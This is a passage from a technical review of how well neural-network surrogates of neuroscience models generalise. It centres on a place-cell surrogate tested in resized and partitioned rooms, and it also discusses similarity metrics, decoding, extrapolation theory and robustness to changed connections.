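*Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* proposes a rival account, in which cells in this region represent where the animal is likely to go next. A standard classification labelled 41 percent of the recorded cells as boundary cells, compared with 36 percent of the cells in the predictive model and all of those in the boundary model. This is weak evidence against the boundary model, because that model never implied that every cell in the region is a boundary cell, but it shows that other mechanisms can produce similar firing.

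None of this affects how well a network imitates the equations, but it does limit what a success would say about rats.

### One room for training, ten for testing

In the circuit that Liu and colleagues simulated, each of 10 place cells receives input from 15 of 100 boundary cells. If those 15 are chosen at random, about 20 boundary cells connect to no place cell, and the surrogate has to learn to ignore their rates. The simulated room was a square with 3.2-metre sides. They calculated every cell's rate at 10,000 positions, as many as in a 100 by 100 grid with points 32 millimetres apart.

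The surrogate is an MLP with six hidden layers of 256 units that maps the rates of the 100 boundary cells to the rates of the 10 place cells. It has about 357,000 weights and offsets, while the rule it has to imitate has 150 connection strengths, a scaling constant and a threshold.

In every test room, the model's equations turned the new walls into boundary-cell rates. The network took these rates as input and replaced only the last step, the weighted sum and threshold. The place cells' connections and threshold stayed the same, so this is an input shift. The task would be much harder for a network that had to work from the positions of the walls.

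Five of the ten test rooms had new dimensions and five had barriers. The changes of size were moderate. A side of 2.8 or 3.6 metres, for example, is an eighth shorter or longer than the original. (Liu and colleagues call this one seventh, which is the difference between 2.8 and 3.2 as a share of the smaller number.)

Squared error and an index of image similarity measured how closely the network's activity maps matched the model's. In the rooms with barriers, most place fields had a squared error below 5 and a similarity above 0.6. The predictions got worse as the room's shape changed more, and the failures occurred where a barrier cut through a place field.

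That pattern makes sense geometrically. In the empty training room, an animal in the middle is far from every wall. A barrier in the middle puts a boundary right beside the animal, so the boundary cells fire in combinations that the training data did not include. Away from the barrier, their firing rates stay closer to those in the training data.

A squared error below 5 is hard to judge because its size depends on how the rates are scaled, and Burgess and Hartley call $A$ an arbitrary constant. Doubling both $A$ and $T$ doubles every rate in the model without changing the shape of any field, but it quadruples the squared error of an equally good fit.

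Place cells are also silent in most of a room, which makes a low average error easier to reach. Suppose a cell's field covers a twentieth of the floor and the cell fires at 10 hertz throughout the field. A network that predicts silence across the whole room has a mean squared error of $0.05\times 10^2=5$, equal to the mark. An error of 5 would be a better result if the real fields are larger or their rates higher, as they may be. Explained variance would show how good the result is.

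### What the similarity index measures

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, comes from Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, who wanted a score for degraded photographs that agrees better with human judgement than squared error does. It compares two images on brightness, contrast and structure. For a place cell, the images are maps of the firing rate at each position. If the true map $x$ and the predicted map $y$ have means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, then

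$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares the two maps' average rates, and the second is large when their rates rise and fall in the same places by similar amounts. Identical maps score 1.

The index is sensitive to shifts in position, the kind that matters for a place field, although Liu and colleagues remark that it ignores shifts. It does nearly ignore shifts in brightness. In *Translation Insensitive Image Similarity in Complex Wavelet Domain*, Wang and Simoncelli (2005) made a photograph uniformly brighter or darker, and it still scored 0.987 against the original. When they moved the photograph slightly to the right or left, the score fell to about 0.40. They call this sensitivity a major drawback of the index, which both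 of them had helped to devise. The score falls because the covariance in the formula compares the two images point by point, and after a shift each point lines up with a different one.

*Dual-grid parameter choice method with application to image deblurring* reports that shifting 230 photographs by less than a pixel lowered their similarity noticeably, while the same shift hardly affected the similarity of smoothed versions. Place fields are smooth, so the remark is less wrong for them than for photographs.

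The formula shows how the similarity score falls when a predicted field has the right size and shape but is in the wrong place. For a bell-shaped field in the 3.2-metre room whose rate falls to 61 percent of its peak 30 centimetres from the centre, a displacement of 10 centimetres gives a score of 0.97, 30 centimetres gives 0.75 and 60 centimetres gives 0.29. These figures treat the whole map as one image and leave out the small constants. The score falls to 0.6 at about 40 centimetres, an eighth of the room's width. A similarity above 0.6 therefore means that the field is roughly where it should be, provided that its size and shape are right.

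The result also depends on how the software applies the formula. Image programs usually calculate the index in many small patches and average the scores. A patch where both maps show no firing scores a perfect 1, because all the means and variances are zero. A network that predicted no firing anywhere would therefore score about 0.7 for a cell that fires in 30 percent of the room, and 0.6 would be a poor result. If the index were calculated once over the whole map, the same prediction would score close to zero, and 0.6 would be a fair result.

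### Reading the animal's position from the rates

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the animal's position can be decoded from the place cells' rates. Their decoder searches stored activity maps for the position that best fits the rates of the ten cells at one moment. They counted how often the decoded position was within 320 millimetres of the true one, a tenth of the side of the training room.

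| Rates to decode | Stored maps | Positions decoded to within 320 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Network's | Network's | 88.8% |
| Circuit model's | Circuit model's | 46.6% |
| Network's | Circuit model's | 1.2% |

The first two rows measure whether each system is consistent with itself. A network could do well on these tests without resembling the circuit. If it had given every place cell some other cell's field, its rates and maps would be mixed up in the same way, so the decoder would still locate the animal. The decoder would also still work if all the network's rates were three times too high.

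The last row tests whether the network can replace the circuit. If the two were interchangeable, a decoder could combine rates from one with maps from the other and still score close to 46.6 percent. The mixed decoder scored 1.2 percent, which is no better than guessing. In a square of this size, random guesses would fall within 320 millimetres of the animal two or three percent of the time, depending on whether distance is measured in a straight line or along the grid.

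Oddly, the animal's position can be decoded almost twice as often from the surrogate as from the original model. The model's threshold probably explains much of the difference. Where all ten of the model's place cells are silent, the decoder receives ten zeros and cannot tell one silent position from another. Where only one cell is active, every position on a ring inside its field gives the same rate. The last layer of an MLP usually has no rectifier, so the surrogate's output in a silent region is not exactly zero but a small error that varies from place to place. Because the same network also produced the stored maps, the decoder can use this error to identify the position. If so, the 88.8 percent partly reflects how distinctive the surrogate's errors are.

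The failure of the mixed case is harder to reconcile with the similarity scores. If most fields were roughly in the right place, the decoder should have landed in or near a cell's field whenever that cell fired strongly, and that alone would have put it well above chance. The decoder may be the cause. Many decoders are probabilistic and rule out any position where a stored map has a cell completely silent but the observed rate is above zero. The network's small errors in cells that should be silent would then exclude the true position nearly every time. A difference in scale between the two sets of rates could have a similar effect.

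A modeller could easily check both causes by adding a small background rate to the circuit's maps, or putting the two sets of rates on a common scale, and running the decoder again. Decoding the circuit's rates with the network's maps would also help. If accuracy recovered, the network would be a usable stand-in with a minor flaw. As the figures stand, anything that had learned to read the original place cells could not read the network's version. This matters if a network is ever to replace a biological circuit, because the neurons that receive the circuit's output would have to interpret the network's output instead.

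Liu and colleagues conclude that trained networks are "able to perform zero-shot generalisation in novel environments", where zero-shot means without any training in those environments. This claim depends on the comparison of activity maps, from which they infer that the network learned the mapping from boundary cells to place cells and did not merely memorise the training room. They add that such networks make many other tasks possible, such as working out where the animal is, which they describe as highly accurate. The decoding is accurate only when position is decoded from the network's rates using the network's own maps.

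## Does success in a changed room show that the network learned the circuit's rule?

A network can learn an approximation of the mapping that works for inputs resembling the training data and goes wrong elsewhere. Such a network could still succeed in a changed room, because the room may produce mostly familiar inputs. Liu and colleagues do not consider this possibility, since they treat memorising the training room as the only alternative to learning the mapping. They also do not report how far the new inputs were from the old ones.

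### What changes when the walls move

The circuit model's equations turn the walls into boundary-cell rates, so the network only has to compute the weighted sum and the threshold. In these equations, a new barrier 50 centimetres to the west has the same effect as an outer wall at that distance. Changing the room therefore shifts the network's inputs, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift.

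Much of a network's ability to generalise can come from how its inputs are encoded. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, split a target function into two steps, $f = g\circ h$, where $h$ turns the raw input into useful features and $g$ is simple. In one experiment, a network had to predict the motion of bodies that attract each other by gravity from their masses, positions and velocities, and it did badly when the masses or distances lay outside the training range. Its predictions there improved when it also received, for each pair of bodies, the mass times the displacement, divided by the cube of the distance. This extra input added no information, since it can be computed from the others, but it left the network only a linear step to learn.

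For the place-cell surrogate, $h$ is the set of boundary-cell equations and $g$ is the rectified sum. A network that received the animal's coordinates instead of boundary-cell activity could fit the training room just as well. But adding a barrier would not change its predictions, because the coordinates would stay the same. The equations that supply the input therefore explain much of the success in changed rooms.

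### How little one room determines

The circuit's rule takes about 160 numbers for all ten place cells, while the MLP has about 357,000 parameters. The training data contain 100,000 target values (ten rates at each of 10,000 positions), many of which are zero. Many different settings of the MLP's weights could fit these values equally well.

Zhang and Young's cortical surrogate shows that spare weights alone do not make a network unreliable, but it was trained on inputs from the whole range of settings in which they later used it. Training in a single room covers far less of a network's input space. The animal's position has only two coordinates, so the 100 boundary-cell rates trace a two-dimensional surface in a 100-dimensional space as it moves around. Training constrains the network on and near that surface.

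It is hard to tell from the response surface in the training room which of two opposite walls a cell responds to. The distances to the east and west walls always add up to 320 centimetres there, so a boundary cell that prefers a wall 100 centimetres to the east and one that prefers a wall 220 centimetres to the west fire most along nearly the same north-south strip. Their response curves differ in width, at about 19 and 27 centimetres, but the overlap between them is about 0.97, where 1 means identical shapes. In the 360-centimetre room, the two strips lie 40 centimetres apart.

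If a place cell receives input from the east cell only, a network that divides the weight between both cells would fit the training-room data almost as well as the correct one, but in the larger room it would spread the place field across two strips. The simulated data contain almost no noise, so enough training could in principle distinguish the two cells' contributions, but gradient descent learns such small differences slowly. Xu and colleagues compare missing combinations of this kind to a set of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

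The sizes of the test rooms also matter. At the centre of the 2.8-metre square room, all four walls are 140 centimetres away. No position in the training room is 140 centimetres from all four walls, but its centre comes close. Every wall there is 20 centimetres farther away, which is slightly less than the width of a boundary cell's response at that distance. At the centre of the 4.0 by 2.4 metre room, two walls are 40 centimetres nearer and two are 40 centimetres farther than at the centre of the training room. That difference is roughly twice the response width for the nearer walls and one and a half times for the farther ones. This fits the finding that predictions got worse as the room's shape changed more.

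### An example with two inputs

A circuit with two boundary cells shows how a network can be perfect in training and still have the wrong rule. Let their rates be $a$ and $b$, and let the place cell fire at

$$F = [\,2a + b - 1\,]_+$$

Suppose that in the training room $b$ always equals $1-a$, as it might if the two cells responded to opposite walls. Then $2a + (1-a) - 1 = a$, so a network that returns $a$ makes no errors there, even though it uses neither $b$ nor the threshold.

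| Input | True rate | Network that returns $a$ | Weighted sum fitted by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.3,\ b=0.7$ (as in training) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $a=b=0.2$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| $a=b=0.9$ | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The last column comes from a plain weighted sum with an offset. If its weights start at zero, gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest weights and offset, $\tfrac{2}{3}a-\tfrac{1}{3}b+\tfrac{1}{3}$. This solution also fits the training data perfectly, but it makes $b$ inhibitory, whereas $b$ excites the place cell in the circuit.

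Choosing a model of the right form would not solve the problem either. For any $t \geq 0$, the rule $[(1+t)a+tb-t]_+$ returns exactly $a$ when $b=1-a$. The circuit has $t=1$, but $t=0$ and $t=5$ fit the training data just as well. At $a=b=0.9$, the rule gives 0.9 with $t=0$ and 4.9 with $t=5$.

If the modeller knows that the rule has this form, a single training example off the line, with the true rate of 1.7 at $a=b=0.9$, would fix $t=1$ and so determine the rule for every input. An MLP trained on the same extra example would correct its output near that point but could still be wrong elsewhere.

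Success in a new room where $b$ still equals $1-a$ can't show whether a network learned the circuit's rule, however strange the room looks. The network that returns $a$ would score perfectly there, as it did in training.

Tests on real data can also measure interpolation when they are meant to measure extrapolation. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined more than 700 tasks in which the test materials had a chemistry or structural symmetry absent from the training data. In most of these tasks, the test materials still lay within the region that the training data covered well, so the tasks measured only interpolation. The models did badly mainly on tasks where the test materials lay outside that region, and on those tasks more data or longer training helped little or even made the results worse.

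The place-cell surrogate has 100-dimensional inputs. The distance from each test input to the nearest training input would be a useful measure of how new the test input is, and it takes seconds to compute. A common definition instead counts an input as extrapolation if it falls outside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in data with more than 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull, even in ordinary tests, which would make this definition less useful here.

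### Theory of extrapolation

Xu and colleagues proved a result about what rectifier networks do far from their data. Take a direction $v$ from the origin and move the input a long way along it, to $tv$. For a very wide MLP with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the squared error,

$$f(tv+hv)-f(tv)\;\to\;\beta_v h \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

for any further step $h>0$, where $\beta_v$ is a constant. The output becomes a straight line in every direction. In experiments with networks of other depths and widths, this happened almost immediately outside the training range. Most curved functions are therefore out of reach. For example, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, consider a rectifier network trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. If it continues along the slope it has at the edge, it follows roughly $6x-9$, which gives 27 at $x=6$, where the true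 value is 36.

The place-cell rule matches the network much better. Along any direction, the weighted sum grows or shrinks steadily, so once the input has moved far enough, the firing rate either stays at zero or changes linearly. The network's output has the same shape, so only its slopes can be wrong.

Xu and colleagues also give a condition under which an MLP learns the correct slopes for a linear target. The training inputs must cover every direction from the origin. Firing rates fail this condition because they are never negative, and in their experiments MLPs made much larger errors when some inputs had only one sign or never varied. For place cells, the missing negative directions don't matter because no room produces negative rates, but one room does not cover all the positive directions either. Xu and colleagues add that a linear model needs less varied data than an MLP to recover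 the same linear rule, because an MLP can represent many more functions.

Rocha and colleagues separate two requirements for a network to extrapolate exactly. Representability means that the network can compute the true rule, and observability means that the training data single out that rule among all those the network can compute. A rectifier network trained on $|x|$ over an interval that includes zero meets both requirements and extrapolates almost perfectly. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth can represent the whole curve, but it lacks observability because its data do not include the other 47 teeth.

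The place-cell surrogate meets the representability requirement, but observability is doubtful. The rule has a crease wherever a cell's weighted sum equals its threshold. With 100 inputs, that crease is a 99-dimensional surface, and the training inputs cross it only along a curve, the edge of the place field.

The changed rooms mostly keep each boundary cell's rate within its old range and change which cells fire together. Dong and Ma (2022) study shifts of this kind in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*. They point out that even two-layer networks have no guarantee of accuracy outside the region of the training data without further assumptions about the shift. They prove a guarantee for models that add up a separate function of each input, $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, provided that no combination of inputs is nearly constant in the training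 data. In the two-cell example, $a+b$ never varies, so the guarantee does not apply. The place-cell rule also does not quite have this form, because the threshold acts on the whole sum.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows that if all the training inputs lie in a flat subspace, the part of each first-layer unit's weights that points out of the subspace keeps its random starting value, because each gradient step changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs. The trained network responds strongly to small changes in directions out of the subspace, although no training example involved them. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the effect, and Liu and colleagues mention neither. The result applies only loosely to the room, whose surface is curved and bends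 through many of the 100 dimensions, so training probably moves most of the weights to some extent.

Training on more positions from the same room would cover the surface more densely but add no inputs outside it. de Hoop, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Cost-Accuracy Trade-Off In Operator Learning With Neural Networks*, tested surrogates of a fluid simulation and of a model of a loaded solid on inputs about twice as large as those in training. Errors were generally higher than on inputs like those in training, and extra training data reduced them more slowly. The gap varied with the problem, so we can't predict from these results how large it would be for place cells.

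### Why a barrier through a place field might cause errors

The network's worst errors occurred where a barrier cut through a place field. Liu and colleagues do not explain these errors, so the explanations here are untested interpretations.

One possible cause is that a barrier makes an input resemble two training positions at once. For example, a place cell that fires 50 centimetres from the west and south walls should gain a second field just east of a barrier in the middle of the room. In that field, the animal is 50 centimetres from both the barrier and the south wall, 110 from the east wall and 270 from the north wall. Two positions in the training room each match three of these four distances. One is the cell's usual field in the south-west corner, where the east wall is 270 centimetres away instead of 110. The other is at the animal's actual coordinates, where the west wall is 210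 centimetres away instead of 50. The cell fires at the first position and is silent at the second, so a network that blends the two could give a weak second field or none.

Another possible cause is inhibition that had no effect during training. Liu and colleagues drew the connection strengths from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, so about 16 percent of them, or 24 of the 150, should be negative. Suppose the place cell in the south-west corner has an inhibitory connection from a boundary cell that prefers a wall 20 centimetres to the east. In the training room, this boundary cell fires only near the east wall, where the place cell is already silent, and inhibition cannot push a rate below zero. A strength of −1, −3 or zero would therefore give practically the same training data. With a barrier 20 centimetres east of the field's centre, the strength would greatly affect the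 place cell's firing. A network that had effectively set it to zero would predict a field where the circuit has a weaker one or none.

The network may also fall back on a default output. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets and found that predictions drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average training output. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the fixed bias terms dominated the output. For a place cell that is silent in most of the room, the average is a low firing rate, and a network that reverted to it would lose the place field.

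Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with the straight-line behaviour. The outputs of networks with many inputs, normalised layers or bounded outputs tend to drift towards a constant, while those of plain regression networks with few inputs continue along a line. The place-cell surrogate has many inputs (100), like the first group, but like the second it probably has no normalised layers and no bound on its output.

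Liu and colleagues describe one field that disappears on one side of a barrier and another that scatters along the end of the room, but they do not make clear whether these fields are in the network's map or the model's. If the network's field disappeared, drift towards the average is a plausible cause. If the model's did, unobserved inhibition is more likely, or the barrier may have hidden a wall that the cell depended on. Plotting the errors against distance from the training surface, and noting whether the network predicted too much or too little firing, would help separate these explanations.

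### What the changed rooms do rule out

The network predicted most fields in ten new rooms, so its approximation must extend some way beyond the training surface. A test in the training room alone could not have shown this. A network that stored a rate for each training input and returned nonsense for anything else would not have predicted those fields, and neither would one whose output off the surface depended mainly on its random starting weights.

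However, a network can partly succeed in this way without learning the true rule. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a network trained to classify handwritten digits and then tested on printed ones. It did relatively well on 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 and poorly on 6, 7 and 9. The paper attributes such failures to test inputs that rely on features the training data did not exercise. On this account, a network does well on new inputs to the extent that they share features with the old ones.

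Liu and colleagues have a better case than these objections may suggest. They claim that the network learned the mapping from boundary cells to place cells, which is a weaker claim than that it works like the circuit. A rectifier network can represent this mapping exactly, and the training examples contain almost no noise. The surface bends through many dimensions, so it constrains the rule much more than the straight line in the two-cell example. Barriers change the place fields drastically, yet most predictions in rooms with barriers passed the thresholds that Liu and colleagues set. Rocha and colleagues would even say that a network generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. On that view, success would imply that the network learned the rule.

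But that last step needs exact success, and a similarity above 0.6 is far from exact. In moderately changed rooms, the network plausibly approximates the mapping, with errors that grow with distance from the training surface. The evidence does not show that it learned a mapping that holds for any room.

### Two missing comparisons

A nearest-neighbour lookup would show how much of the network's success requires learning. For each new input, it finds the most similar of the 10,000 training inputs and returns the place-cell rates stored with it. Although the lookup has no rule, it would predict the field well in the south-west corner of the 3.6-metre room, because the nearest training input comes from the same corner of the training room. Liu and colleagues report that in the most altered rooms the network still did well for two cells whose fields lie near the border, which is also where a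 lookup should do best.

Fields in the middle of a stretched room are a better test. Suppose a place cell has two inputs, one that responds most strongly to a wall 160 centimetres to the west and one that responds most strongly to a wall 160 centimetres to the east. Each contributes 1 at its peak, and the cell's threshold is 1.2. At the centre of the training room, the inputs sum to 2 and the cell fires at 0.8. At the centre of the 3.6-metre room, both walls are 180 centimetres away, so each input contributes about 0.68 and the cell fires at only 0.16. The lookup would still return 0.8, which is five times too high. Correct predictions for such fields would be strong evidence that the network had learned the rule, but the published averages combine these fields with the easy cases.

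The other comparison is a single rectified sum for each place cell, trained on the same data. It has 100 weights and a threshold per cell, or 1,010 numbers in all, about 350 times fewer than the MLP. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, give a reason to expect it to do well. They prove that if the true rule belongs to the family of models being fitted, and the best fit is unique, then ordinary fitting on the training data is as good as any method for a shifted set of inputs, up to a constant factor. With $n$ training examples, the extra error on the new inputs is at most of the order of

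$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

where $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ measure how much information the training and test inputs carry about the model's parameters. For a linear model, a combination of inputs that varies equally in both rooms contributes 1 to the numerator. If its variance is 100 times larger in the new room, it contributes 100, and if it never varies in the training room, the bound becomes infinite, as in the two-cell example.

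The theorem does not strictly cover a rectified sum, which has a kink and may have several best fits. Inside a place field, however, the rule is linear and the same reasoning applies. Ge and colleagues suggest that very large models approximately meet the requirement that a model contain the true rule. The MLP contains it exactly, but its best fit is not unique because many settings of its weights fit the training data equally well.

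If the lookup matched the network, the changed rooms would be too easy a test to show that the network had learned the rule. If the single sum did much better than the network, the training data would have contained enough information to find the rule, and the network would have missed it. If the single sum also failed beside the barriers, the training room would probably be the cause, and a different network trained on the same room would probably fail beside the barriers too.

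## How do surrogates fare when the stimuli, the parameters or the circuit change?

The changed rooms gave the place-cell surrogate new inputs, but the circuit stayed the same. Real circuits also change, because experience strengthens and weakens their connections, and a surrogate trained before such a change describes the old circuit. Liu and colleagues tested this situation on the most complicated of their artificial circuits.

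### Changing the connections

They changed every existing connection by adding a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The original strengths have a standard deviation of 1, so $\sigma$ is the size of the change relative to their spread. They tried values of $\sigma$ from $e^{-7}$ (about 0.001) to $e^{4}$ (about 55). For each value, they passed the original inputs through the altered circuit, rescaled the outputs as before, and compared the trained networks with untrained ones.

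The trained networks kept their advantage up to $\sigma=e^{-4}$, or 1.8 percent of the spread. Beyond $e^{-2}$, about 13.5 percent, they did worse than an untrained MLP. Liu and colleagues call a 1.8 percent change to every connection "quite considerable" and describe the networks in their abstract as robust to biological plasticity. They cite no measurement of how much real connections change, so it is hard to say whether 1.8 percent is a lot. They also acknowledge that a learning rule would be more realistic than noise.

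The surrogate has no input for the connection strengths, so when they change, it still returns the same output for the same spike counts. Higher accuracy on the original circuit would not have helped.

It is less obvious why training should make a network worse than no training at all. Liu and colleagues blame a distributional shift, in which the altered circuit's outputs have a completely different distribution. But they rescaled those outputs, so each one has the same mean and spread as before. The pairing of inputs with outputs matters more. Let $V$ be the variance of the outputs, $R^2$ the share of it that the network explained on the old circuit, and $c$ the correlation between the old and new outputs. If the new part of the output is unrelated to the network's predictions, the error on the altered circuit is roughly

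$$E' \approx V\,\big[1+R^2(1-2c)\big]$$

For $c=1$, this is the old error, $V(1-R^2)$. For $c=0.5$, it is $V$, the same as always predicting the mean. An untrained MLP has about the same error because its outputs are usually close to zero. For $c=0$ and an $R^2$ of 0.67, the error is $1.67V$. The trained network then does worse than the untrained one because it still makes definite predictions based on the old circuit.

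By this estimate, the small changes to the weights had cut the correlation between old and new outputs to about one half. This suggests that the artificial circuit, with its four random layers, feedback and inhibition, is very sensitive to its weights. A place cell with 15 equally active inputs of strength 1 is much less sensitive. Noise of 13.5 percent in its weights would change its weighted sum by about $0.135/\sqrt{15}$, or 3.5 percent, though the threshold would magnify the effect on its firing rate. Liu and colleagues did not run the experiment on their place-cell circuit, where a surrogate might have stayed accurate under larger changes.

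They then retrained the networks on data from the altered circuit. After small changes, the previously trained networks performed better at first, but within a few passes through the data they were indistinguishable from networks that started from random weights. Oláh and colleagues gained more from retraining only the upper layers of their single-neuron network after they moved the neuron's potassium channels, but they had changed one property of one cell rather than every connection in a circuit.

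A surrogate can follow a changed connection if the connection strength is one of its inputs, as in Zhang and Young's cortical surrogate. The mapping shift then becomes an input shift. This works for four connection strengths, but the artificial circuit has more than 100,000 connections, too many to sample. The modeller would have to summarise them, as Ghafourpour and colleagues did with six features per cell. Even so, their network's predicted spike counts for unseen cells were off by half.

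### Moving a trained network to another animal's wiring

Networks built on measured wiring can still fail when the circuit changes. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes networks trained on the wiring of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. The researchers transferred each network's trained parameters to another fly's wiring without retraining. The median error was 87 degrees, close to the 90 expected from random guessing. The procedure for matching one wiring to another did not cause the failures, because a network transferred onto its own wiring by the same procedure kept its performance. The best uniform rescaling of the connection strengths lowered the error only to 83 degrees.

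The paper also reports a much smaller change, a 5 percent reduction in every weight. Some of the networks had been trained with random noise in their weights and activity.

| Noise during training | Error on own wiring | Error after shrinking all weights by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6° | 67° |
| 0.25 | 7.9° | 46° |
| 0.5 | 11.7° | 25° |
| 1.0 | 21.4° | 22° |

The most accurate networks were the most sensitive to the change. Training with noise made networks more tolerant of it, but those trained with the most noise were already 21 degrees off before the change. Noise training did not solve the larger problem, since half of the transplanted networks had been trained with noise at the 0.5 level.

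### Place cells that switch maps

Liu and colleagues kept the place cells' connections fixed from room to room, but real place cells can remap when their surroundings change. A cell may switch to an unrelated field, fall silent or start firing. Muller and Kubie first demonstrated remapping in 1987, according to *Hippocampal Signatures of Episodic Memory*. When they doubled the area of an enclosure, some of the cells remapped. A cell's field in a circular enclosure was unrelated to its field in a square one.

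Place cells can change where they fire almost completely between environments. *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment* reports recordings from mice on two circular tracks that had different visual cues, with extra tactile cues on one track. Of the 58 cells with a place field on both tracks, 3 percent had it in the same location on both. The average correlation between a cell's activity on the two tracks was 0.02.

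Changes to the walls are not always what makes place cells remap. Lever recalls recording from three rats in a box of 32 movable wall pieces that could form a square or a near-circle. The place cells remapped between the two shapes, but when Lever swapped the shapes, the firing depended on where the box stood in the laboratory, not on its shape. The evidence comes from few cells, but it is hard for the boundary-cell model to explain, because moving the whole box across the room doesn't change the walls that boundary cells respond to.

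The animal's experience also affects how the cells fire. Bostock and colleagues replaced a black cue card with a white one in an otherwise identical chamber. At first few cells changed their firing, but after several alternations between the cards, the cells began to distinguish them. A surrogate that also received the card's colour as input would still fail, because the same card in the same chamber gave different firing on different occasions. It would need some record of the animal's experience. Part of the signal it lacks may come from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin* (Latuske, Kornienko and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that neurons there can trigger remapping.

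The largest room that Liu and colleagues used has only 27 percent more floor area than the training room, and doubling the area affected only some of the cells Muller and Kubie recorded. A rat might therefore keep its map in most of the resized rooms. If it did remap, even a perfect copy of the model would predict the wrong fields.

### Parameters outside the training range

Networks that infer a circuit's parameters from its activity also have trouble when the parameters change. Le and Li (2022), in *Supervised Parameter Estimation of Neuron Populations from Multiple Firing Events*, simulated 300 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons, varying four connection strengths and the average delays with which excitatory and inhibitory signals arrive. They counted each population's spikes in 5-millisecond steps over two seconds, giving 800 numbers per simulation, and trained several kinds of model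 on 99,000 simulations to recover the six parameters.

A convolutional network did best. Le and Li reran the simulator with the network's parameter estimates and compared the new spikes with the originals. The simulator is random, so two runs with identical parameters differ, and the network's error was about the same size as that difference.

Le and Li then widened the parameter ranges by 10, 20 and 50 percent and drew test cases only from the added parts, so that all six parameters lay outside their training ranges at once. Errors in both the parameters and the reproduced spikes grew with each widening, but the spike patterns still looked much like the originals, even when the parameters were far off. Le and Li suspect this is because the activity barely depends on some combinations of parameters. A modeller can therefore catch some bad estimates by running the simulator once on the network's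 estimate, which takes four to six seconds, but will miss those that produce spikes much like the originals.

Older methods search for the parameters afresh for each new recording, running the simulator on one candidate after another. Le and Li point out that these methods do not degrade outside a training range, because they carry nothing over from earlier cases. That follows from how the methods work, but the out-of-range experiment tested only the trained models. Both simulator-based searches in the paper started with parameters drawn from the same ranges as the training data, and a search that never left those ranges would also miss parameters outside them.

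Within the ranges, the network was much more accurate than the searches. It took about 0.02 seconds per case, while a genetic algorithm took 27 minutes and a Bayesian search 13.6 hours. Simulating the training data took 4.5 hours on 24 processors, which is as much processor time as about 240 genetic searches or eight Bayesian ones. A modeller with a few unusual recordings might still prefer to search, if the search can cover a wide enough range.

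### New stimuli for networks fitted to real neurons

Networks fitted to recordings are judged against a living brain's responses, which vary from trial to trial. Researchers therefore divide a network's score by a noise ceiling, the score a perfect model could reach on such variable data.

Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, recorded from seven macaques as they viewed 8,233 photographs. Most of the 640 electrodes were in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. In their models, an image network already trained on other pictures turns each photograph into a list of features, and a weighted sum of those features predicts a neuron's firing rate. Only the weights in the sum are fitted to the neural data.

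They ranked each session's photographs by one property, such as hue, saturation or contrast, held out the quarter with the highest values, and trained on the rest. They then compared the score on the held-out quarter, measured as the squared correlation divided by the ceiling, with the score on a random quarter. All eight image networks did worse on the held-out values. They kept between 20 and 66 percent of their ordinary score, with the lowest figure for predicting responses to highly saturated images.

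The size of the drop was partly predictable. Madan and colleagues used the features of an image network to measure the distance from each test image to the most similar training image, then averaged these distances over the test set. Scores tended to fall as the average distance grew, with a rank correlation of −0.45 across all the held-out properties. They call the distance a strong predictor, but a correlation of −0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. A modeller could use the distance to spot a risky test set, but not to tell how bad the predictions will be. No comparable measurement is available for the changed rooms.

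Madan and colleagues acknowledge that the image networks had probably seen similar pictures during training, so the weak point is more likely to be the weighted sum. It can give weight to the wrong feature when two features always vary together in the data used to fit it, as the distances to opposite walls did in the training room.

Synthetic images are a harder test. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, used recordings from three macaques in area V4, a middle stage of the visual system. When the weights were fitted to pictures of objects, a standard image network's predictions for new pictures of objects correlated above 0.6 with the responses at 85 percent of recording sites. For computer-generated abstract patterns, the correlation was above 0.6 at only 38 percent of sites and below 0.4 at 40 percent. Fitting the weights to the abstract patterns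 instead gave good predictions for those patterns and almost none for the pictures of objects. The network's features could support good predictions for either kind of image, but weights fitted to only one kind did not work well for both.

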